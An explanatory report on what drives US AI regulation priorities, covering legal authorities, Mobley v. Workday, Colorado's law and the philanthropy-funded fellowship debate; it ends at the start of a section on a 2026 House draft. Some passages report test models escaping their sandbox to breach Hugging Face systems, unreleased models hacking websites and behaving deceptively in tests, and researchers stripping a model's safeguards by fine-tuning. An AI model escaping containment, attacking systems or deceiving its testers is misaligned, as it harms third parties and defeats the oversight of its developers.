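# How lobbying, institutions and agency structure shape US AI regulation priorities

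## Who can make AI rules in the United States

Artificial intelligence regulation in the United States comes from federal statutes, agency rules, presidential orders, state laws and court decisions. Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but Congress had not passed a general AI statute. Much of the new law has come from the states. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI.

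Those bills deal with very different dangers. One may concern software that screens job applicants unfairly, while another may concern a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. Legislators and agencies have limited time, staff and political capital, so they have to choose which dangers to address. Their choice depends partly on who has the legal power to act.

### Five sources of law

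Congress has the strongest power to regulate AI. It can create an agency, give it power to license or inspect, fund its staff and override state law. It has also legislated on particular AI harms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, once the victim notifies them. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. But a bill needs a majority in the House, usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Congress also tends to leave technical detail to agencies.

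An agency can write rules with the force of law, but only within a power that Congress has delegated to it. Without one, it can publish guidance and standards that companies are free to ignore. The usual procedure for making a rule is notice and comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It has four steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice sets out the legal authority for the rule and its proposed terms or subject.
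2. The public sends comments. Companies, trade associations, advocacy groups and private citizens can all write in. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, in its outline *Federal Rulemaking Process*, puts the comment period at 30 days or more.
3. The agency reviews the comments and decides what to change. It must respond to the significant objections, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them.
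4. The agency publishes the final rule, with its reasons and the date on which the rule takes effect.

For major rules, a White House office reviews the draft before the first step and again before the last. The whole process often takes more than a year. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021) explains that the same procedure applies when an agency amends or repeals a rule. This protects existing rules, because a new administration generally has to go through all four steps to repeal its predecessor's final rule.

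Executive orders are much quicker to make and to undo. An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal agencies. It can have the force of law, but only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make private companies report on their largest models and the safety tests they ran on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the National Constitution Center, Congress can also override an order by passing a law, but only if the president was using power that Congress had delegated.

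State legislatures can pass AI laws without a grant of power from Congress. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a legally protected group worse or produces worse results for it. The legislature then delayed the act's start to June 2026 at the earliest. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, instead apply to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws define these models by computing power, developer revenue or capability. Both acts require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for failing to do so. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two acts as a de facto national standard for catastrophic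 AI risks.

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption, and getting it to do so has become one of the main goals of AI lobbying. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A president cannot preempt state laws by order alone. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump instead directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

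Finally, courts decide what these instruments mean and whether they are valid. Federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that such broad bans could chill parody and satire. Judges can also make law where legislators have not acted. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, and a ruling in such a case could establish what care a company owes its users. But a court has to wait for someone to sue, and it rules on the dispute in front of it. Its decisions can also limit what other branches may do. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models that anyone can download and run.

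### Which federal body holds which power

Eight federal bodies come up constantly in disputes over AI priorities. Their powers are very unequal.

| Role | Body | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces existing law against particular harms | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can act against companies for unfair or deceptive business practices |
| | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Investigates job discrimination and can sue private employers, but cannot write binding rules under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute |
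| | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Writes and enforces rules for consumer finance, including the ban on discrimination in lending |
| | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Can keep many medical devices, including diagnostic software, off the market until it clears or approves them |
| Sets voluntary standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publishes standards and measurement methods; cannot compel companies to use them |
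| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST | Tests frontier models by agreement with their developers; has no power to regulate them |
| Holds security powers | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Can require a license to transfer controlled goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons |
| | National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under a June 2026 order; cannot use that order to force a developer to hand one over |

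The four enforcement agencies can act on AI without waiting for an AI law, because existing laws on discrimination and lending still apply when employers and lenders use software. The agencies' leaders, who change with the administration, decide how hard to pursue such cases. These powers are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. An agency that prosecutes unfair practices or biased hiring usually has to identify a practice and someone it has hurt or is likely to hurt, and a model's potential to help build a weapon involves neither in the ordinary sense.

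NIST and CAISI work directly on frontier models, but only with the companies' consent. No federal statute requires a developer to pass a safety test before releasing a general-purpose model. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presented Congress with the question of whether such a requirement was warranted.

BIS can impose binding requirements on a company within a day. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its quickest tool is the "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a named company without notice and comment. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department applied its export powers to an AI model in June 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis for that step plausible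 but far from settled. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are fairly clearly "technology" that the bureau can control. It is much less clear whether a foreigner who only types questions to a model on an American server is receiving an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

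So the federal government's fastest binding power over frontier models belongs to an office whose statute was written to address foreign access, not discrimination or the possibility that a model escapes its developer's control.

### Near-term, catastrophic and existential risk

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud or harm to children. A typical case is a screening program that rejects qualified applicants because of their age. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties or other very large-scale damage, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual example starts with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators'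 intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Loss of control becomes existential if it is permanent.

Cyberattacks are both a present harm and a possible future disaster, so these terms don't form a timeline. Language models can already write targeted phishing emails in bulk and find flaws in code, and a hostile state could use the same tools to attack critical infrastructure. *Mapping AI Policy* puts phishing and AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction in one category, "security threats", alongside five others: misinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm and psychological harm. Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of the overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to selected companies and agencies, because the model's hacking ability could help them repair their own systems but could also help an attacker break into them. Chatham House recounts this in *The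 US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

It is better to distinguish harms by how large they could be, how certain they are and whether anyone can reverse them. These differences also affect the choice of policy tool. A lawsuit can compensate a rejected job applicant but would be of little use after a pandemic.

A remedy for one danger also does not always help with another. *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a 2023 guide from the federal advisory group NAIAC, gives the example of computing power. Outside researchers may need more of it to examine AI systems for inaccuracy, while the government might want to restrict access to it to reduce existential risk. The group declined to rank the harms on its list, and complained that advocates of regulation often fail to specify which harm their proposal would address.

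### From the 2022 blueprint to the federal actions of 2026

The federal position has changed direction more than once, nearly always by presidential action:

- October 2022: Biden's White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy, with no legal force.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed the order that imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers.
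- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- Later in January 2025: Trump made "global AI dominance" national policy in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025) and asked for an action plan within 180 days.
- July 2025: The administration published America's AI Action Plan, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) counts as part of a deregulatory, "innovation first" approach.
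- 11 December 2025: Trump signed the order against state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, and ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for everyone; one of them, Fable 5, returned to the public on 1 July.
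- August 2026: The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but kept it private, according to the Center for American Progress; it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.
- 29 September to 4 October 2026: The White House announced an accord with the industry, and Trump then announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

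Congress enacted none of these measures. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and sidesteps ordinary rulemaking. The same objection applies to other measures on the list. The administration does not call its approach regulation. When it presented the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Yet the new task force, which has 120 days to do its work, soon told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

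The name of that body, the Super Intelligence Force, reflects a potentially misleading change in federal vocabulary. In *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, Trump directed every executive agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. The federal term is much broader because the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers even a simple program that recommends whom to hire. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

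Statutes still use the old term, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using it. Federal agencies have mostly switched to the new one, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the State Department's page for one program. Searches of federal documents from late 2026 therefore need to include both terms.

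### Five views of what drives the priorities

Observers disagree about why some AI dangers get binding rules and others do not. Some think US institutions prioritize near-term harms because agencies, courts and elected officials find it easier to act for identifiable victims under existing laws. Others believe concern about catastrophic risk has drawn money and official attention away from people whom AI systems are hurting now. A third view is that industry sets the priorities through lobbying, election spending and the government's dependence on companies for technical knowledge. Opponents of new rules argue that advocates and officials use both near-term and catastrophic risks to justify too much regulation, which harms innovation and competition. Still others think national security sets the priorities, and that the government acts on an AI danger mainly when it looks like a threat from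 a foreign rival or a weakness in the country's defenses.

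## The view that US institutions favour near-term harms

Some AI safety advocates and legal scholars think that American institutions deal with bias and consumer fraud much more readily than with rare disasters. This can happen even if nobody has decided that bias matters more, because agencies enforce existing laws, courts hear people who have already been harmed, and politicians answer to current voters. Few of these routines apply to a disaster that has not happened yet. The blunter advocates predicted that the government would write many rules about AI bias and almost none that would help prevent human extinction.

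The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes the scholarly case for this view in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). "Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt surveyed the main American and European proposals for regulating AI and concluded that most targeted immediate risks. None of the major US proposals referred to general-purpose AI systems, although a defect in one such model can spread to every product built on it. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework barely mentioned misuse, even though researchers had already adapted drug-discovery software to design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours. Kolt also points out that all five principles in the Blueprint address the reader as "you". They cover harms to individuals, such as abusive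 data practices, but do little to address damage to elections or public institutions.

Kolt's category of black swans is much wider than existential risk. It includes the erosion of democratic institutions and the amplification of bias on a huge scale, and Kolt does not ask regulators to care less about bias. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use many unrelated strategies in case one fails, choose strategies that still work as AI spreads, and keep testing new ones. The most demanding proposal is to give extra weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis. The pure form of this is the maximin rule, under which a regulator picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom Kolt relies here, considers maximin a poor guide to most policy but useful where nobody can assign probabilities.

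The survey has limits as evidence. It compares what documents mention, and the two main US documents were voluntary, so it can't show what the government required companies to do. The latest US proposals it discusses date from September 2023, a month before Biden's order on frontier-model testing.

### Why present harms get attention first

The simplest mechanism is existing law. Title VII and the FTC Act already cover discrimination and deception by companies that use software, but no federal statute explicitly covers loss of control of an AI system. Officials can therefore open a case over a biased screening program now, but may have to ask Congress for a new law to deal with a model that escapes human control.

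In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin call existing legal doctrine "ill-equipped" for highly capable AI. They object that most legal thinking concerns particular uses of the technology, such as driving or lending. They open with an experiment in which MIT researchers spent roughly $200 on extra training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model, which then gave step-by-step advice on recreating a deadly influenza virus. They concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. A rule about lending or hiring would not have applied to that model at any stage, and the scholars call for regulating AI as a technology, including during research and development.

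People who have already suffered harm can also sue and vote. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A rejected job applicant may be able to show this, but someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic in ten years cannot. The argument about voting is weaker because, although people who are not yet born cannot vote, many of those whom an AI catastrophe might kill in the next decade are adults who can. However, nobody knows which model would hurt them, or when, so they have less reason to organize than someone who has already been rejected for a job.

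Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. By their estimate, a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Kolt adds that lawmakers, like other people, tend to overlook rare but very harmful events, and that conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss dangers that are hard to quantify. However, the voting study concerned natural disasters, for which there is no company to blame. A politician may gain votes by confronting an unpopular AI company before anything has gone wrong.

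Existing expertise also favours near-term harms. Since 1978 federal agencies have used the "four-fifths rule" as a rough check on hiring procedures. An investigator divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a screening program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. That doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives the investigator a reason to ask the employer for an explanation. No agency has a comparably settled test for whether a model will escape its developer's control, and many of the people who could design one work for AI companies.

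Finally, protection from disaster benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to get it, so each person has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Kolt describes a similar problem with AI coding tools. If a tool introduces a security flaw, the people who use the finished software bear the heaviest losses as a group. But each of them may lose only a little, and most would struggle to prove that the tool's developer was at fault. The developer therefore bears only a fraction of the losses and has little reason to prevent them.

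Older job applicants are better placed, because an existing organization already represents them. In February 2026 the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the retirees' group, asked to file a brief supporting applicants who were suing over hiring software, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). But catastrophic risk now has lobbyists too, because wealthy donors fund them. The mechanism explains why this lobby formed late and depends on a few donors, but it does not show that the lobby must be weak.

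### A biased hiring tool and an escaping model

The applicants AARP supported are plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case on AI hiring. Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening software and says he received no offers, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights.

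He could sue under existing statutes: Title VII for race, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 for age, and the Americans with Disabilities Act for disability. The EEOC, a federal agency, also backed him when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Mobley's case depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent. In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose, but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. This pattern is likely to be common in AI cases, since a plaintiff can seldom show that anyone meant a program to reject older or Black applicants.

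In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday then argued that the age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive (HR Dive 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

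More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs now also want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. On 10 November 2026 the company opposed this and also asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also notes that applicants describe being rejected or ignored in the same way by the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates, almost four years after Mobley sued.

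A company testing a model that might break out of its test environment faces no mandatory federal safety test. To act against the company, the FTC would have to explain which consumers the model was likely to injure, unless the company had made a misleading promise about safety. The Commerce Department's export powers would not stop the model from escaping inside the United States. Nobody can sue for an injury that hasn't happened. The frontier-model laws of California and New York fill only part of this gap.

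The comparison stopped being hypothetical on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment. The models had compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The incident had an injured party, and ordinary computer-crime law arguably applied. In September, a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco for violating California's hacking statute. Its complaint also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging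 Face Breach* (2026).

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested the technology without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (Deccan Chronicle 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

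Old statutes are an awkward fit for this case. California's hacking law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and LASST, the nonprofit bringing the case, is neither. LASST also alleges an unfair business practice that threatens the public, so the court may have to decide whether an advocacy group can sue over a danger to the public in general. The federal hacking statute mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and a company whose agents broke out during a test will deny that it intended any such access.

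Even so, plaintiffs found a statute to sue under within about ten weeks of the disclosure. This counts against the claim that American law offers nothing against loss of control, although the law provided no way to act beforehand.

### The enforcement record of 2022 to 2024

In 2023 there was plenty of recent evidence for the institutional view. On 25 April the EEOC, the FTC, the CFPB and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on discrimination and bias in automated systems. Without creating new duties, they announced that existing law already covered such systems and that they intended to enforce it. They also described how bias arises from unrepresentative data, models too opaque for anyone to check, and developers who misjudge how customers will use a product. The statement did not deal with loss of control, which none of the four had a mandate to prevent.

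Each agency had already begun to apply its own law. The EEOC published guidance in 2022 on hiring software that screens out disabled people, and a month after the joint statement it explained how the four-fifths rule applies to algorithms. The CFPB told lenders in 2022 that they still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit when a complex algorithm made the decision. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, accusing it of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and in August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to settle. That December the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods.

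This shows what the agencies cared about, but it amounts to little regulation. The guidance was not binding, and the sums were small. The iTutorGroup case required no new thinking about AI, because the EEOC alleged that someone had programmed a simple age cutoff. The Biden administration did more about algorithmic discrimination than any other, yet its October 2023 executive order also included a binding federal measure specifically on catastrophic risk.

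Colorado went further than any federal agency. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or strongly influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programs, assess the effects of their systems every year and notify the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists these duties in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The act is probably the best single piece of evidence for the institutional view, because the legislature could have addressed any danger from AI and chose to address discrimination.

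### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

The federal effort against algorithmic discrimination collapsed within months of President Trump taking office in January 2025. That month the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, including the document it had cited in support of Mobley. On 23 April Trump signed the order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they relied on disparate impact. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

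This mattered more for AI than the withdrawn guidance did. Without disparate impact, an agency usually has to prove intent, and *Mobley* shows how hard that is when software does the screening. But Trump could not repeal the doctrine itself, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and the Supreme Court recognized it under the age statute in 2005. Private plaintiffs can still use it, which is why Mobley's case has continued. Lin even relied on the EEOC's older reading of the age statute after the agency had stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims.

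The next order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, used "bias" in a different sense. Signed by Trump on 23 July 2025, it told agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its main target was diversity, equity and inclusion, which it described as distorting AI output. One of its examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Biden's agencies had worried that software would disadvantage minorities, while Trump's order targeted attempts to correct for that. The order applies only to what the government buys, so it does not help rejected job applicants.

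The federal government continued to act on other near-term harms. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, and that September the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The commission was less active in other areas. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews, because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

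Colorado's retreat took longer and had more than one cause. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in both the regular and special sessions of 2025, according to the privacy group EPIC (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). Legislators only postponed it, from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to the business publication CFO Dive. The state's attorney general then said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

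On 14 May 2026 Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and drops the term altogether, according to CFO Dive. It also ends the annual impact assessments. Companies that use automated technology in important decisions must still disclose this and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must write rules clarifying the disclosure duties by then, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

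The first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination never came into force in its original form. The Trump administration had supported xAI's lawsuit, but it was only partly responsible for this outcome. Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and governor's office, many of them had wanted changes since 2024, and the replacement had broad support from both parties, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports.

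Other places still regulate AI discrimination in employment. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest state provision of its kind. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software and can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

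By then federal attention had moved to frontier models. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The incidents behind the inquiry included unreleased models hacking websites and behaving deceptively in tests, which is much closer to loss of control than to a biased loan decision.

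The subpoenas nevertheless legally concern consumer protection, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC Act covers both deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices, and investigators could use the marketing materials they requested to compare what the companies promised with what their models did. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends directly on whether a developer can control its model. The subpoenas only gather evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

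### Institutions or one administration?

Institutions alone do not easily explain the reversal. Between 2023 and 2026, federal policy on algorithmic discrimination went from a joint promise by four agencies to an instruction to stop using the main doctrine. Over that period the civil-rights statutes, the FTC Act, the rules on who may sue and the election calendar stayed much the same, but the people running the agencies changed. Much of the priority that Kolt and others observed was therefore the Biden administration's choice, though existing law made it easy to carry out.

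Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that institutions make some actions easier than others, and that a president then chooses among the easier ones. Trump dropped discrimination as a priority but kept the protection of children and victims of fake intimate images, who are also identifiable people with sympathetic stories. When his administration turned to frontier models, it borrowed from consumer protection and export control because no statute on loss of control existed. The lawsuits over Hugging Face followed a breach with a known victim. Mobley can continue his lawsuit without the EEOC because Congress gave people like him a right to sue, which people threatened by a future disaster lack.

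This reply keeps the mechanisms but gives up the advocates' original prediction of many rules about bias and almost none about catastrophe. In late 2025, before the Hugging Face breach, California and New York adopted frontier-model laws without waiting for identifiable victims. A few months later, Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination, withdrawing protection from people who could have used it.

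The argument is more defensible as the narrower claim that US institutions can more easily investigate an AI company after an incident than make it prove beforehand that its model is safe. This is as true under Trump as it was under Biden. If Congress required such proof before a major disaster had occurred, that would be evidence against even the narrower claim.

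## The view that catastrophic risk has displaced present harms

Many AI ethics researchers, civil-rights groups and consumer advocates argue that talk of catastrophe draws lawmakers toward hypothetical dangers while people already harmed by AI systems go unprotected. They also think this focus benefits the companies that build frontier models, because an executive who warns of a future superhuman system appears responsible and makes the company's product seem powerful. A law about the data the company takes, or the job applicants its software rejects, would cost it money now.

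People who hold this view object to how Congress and the agencies use their limited time. They can still accept that AI could cause a disaster.

### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization.

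The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Nine days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and flooding the internet with synthetic media. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic content and document their training data.

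The dispute grew on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Critics took this as evidence that the companies liked the subject. In June a *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk served the companies' agenda because it let executives and technologists dominate the debate and shut out the people AI was affecting.

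Critics could easily point to people AI had already harmed. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her photograph. Vice President Kamala Harris took up the critics' point in London that November, on the first day of a British summit on AI safety. She described an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

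Harris's speech is also a reason to doubt that the letters displaced much in Washington that year. On 25 April, between the two letters, four federal agencies jointly promised to enforce existing law against biased software. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI that autumn. One dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered work, elections, privacy and the use of AI in areas such as housing and health care. Survey experiments have also found that reading about AI catastrophe does not make people care less about present harms, though these experiments measure public concern rather than how congressional committees spend their time.

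### Fellows paid by philanthropies

A more specific version of the argument concerns staff. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few members employ anyone with technical training. Many offices therefore take fellows paid by outside organizations. These fellows work much like other aides and may draft hearing questions, memos or parts of a bill.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit created in 2022. Horizon fellows had worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, which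 both handle AI bills, and in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Washington toward a focus on existential risk and toward a licensing system for advanced models, which could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

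Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed this. They described the fellowships as a way to bring scarce expertise into government, and said the funder did not choose the fellows or direct their work. Fellows answer to the office that takes them on, and a senator can ignore a fellow's advice.

Two months later Bordelon reported that large technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, had helped pay for six AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. So both philanthropies worried about extinction and companies with a direct commercial interest were supplying Congress with AI staff.

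Politico documented who paid the fellows and where they worked. It is much harder to establish that the fellows changed what those offices did, because the offices that asked for fellows may already have wanted help with catastrophic risk. Congress did not adopt the licensing system that worried the critics, and the AI roadmap that Schumer's bipartisan group published in May 2024 did not call for one.

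The network survived the controversy. Horizon kept recruiting new classes of fellows, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. But a House draft bill in June 2026 reflected suspicion of outside staff. One section would bar temporary fellows, contractors and consultants from doing AI work for an agency until they and the agency's head certified that they would not perform "inherently governmental functions", which are tasks, such as making policy decisions, that only officials may carry out. The section would not apply to fellows in Congress, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the discussion draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

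### The Great American AI Act

That draft is a better test of the displacement argument than the fellowships, because it shows what lawmakers chose to make binding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page text on 4 June 2026 with the support of two more members from each party. They called it a discussion draft and asked for comments before introducing a bill.

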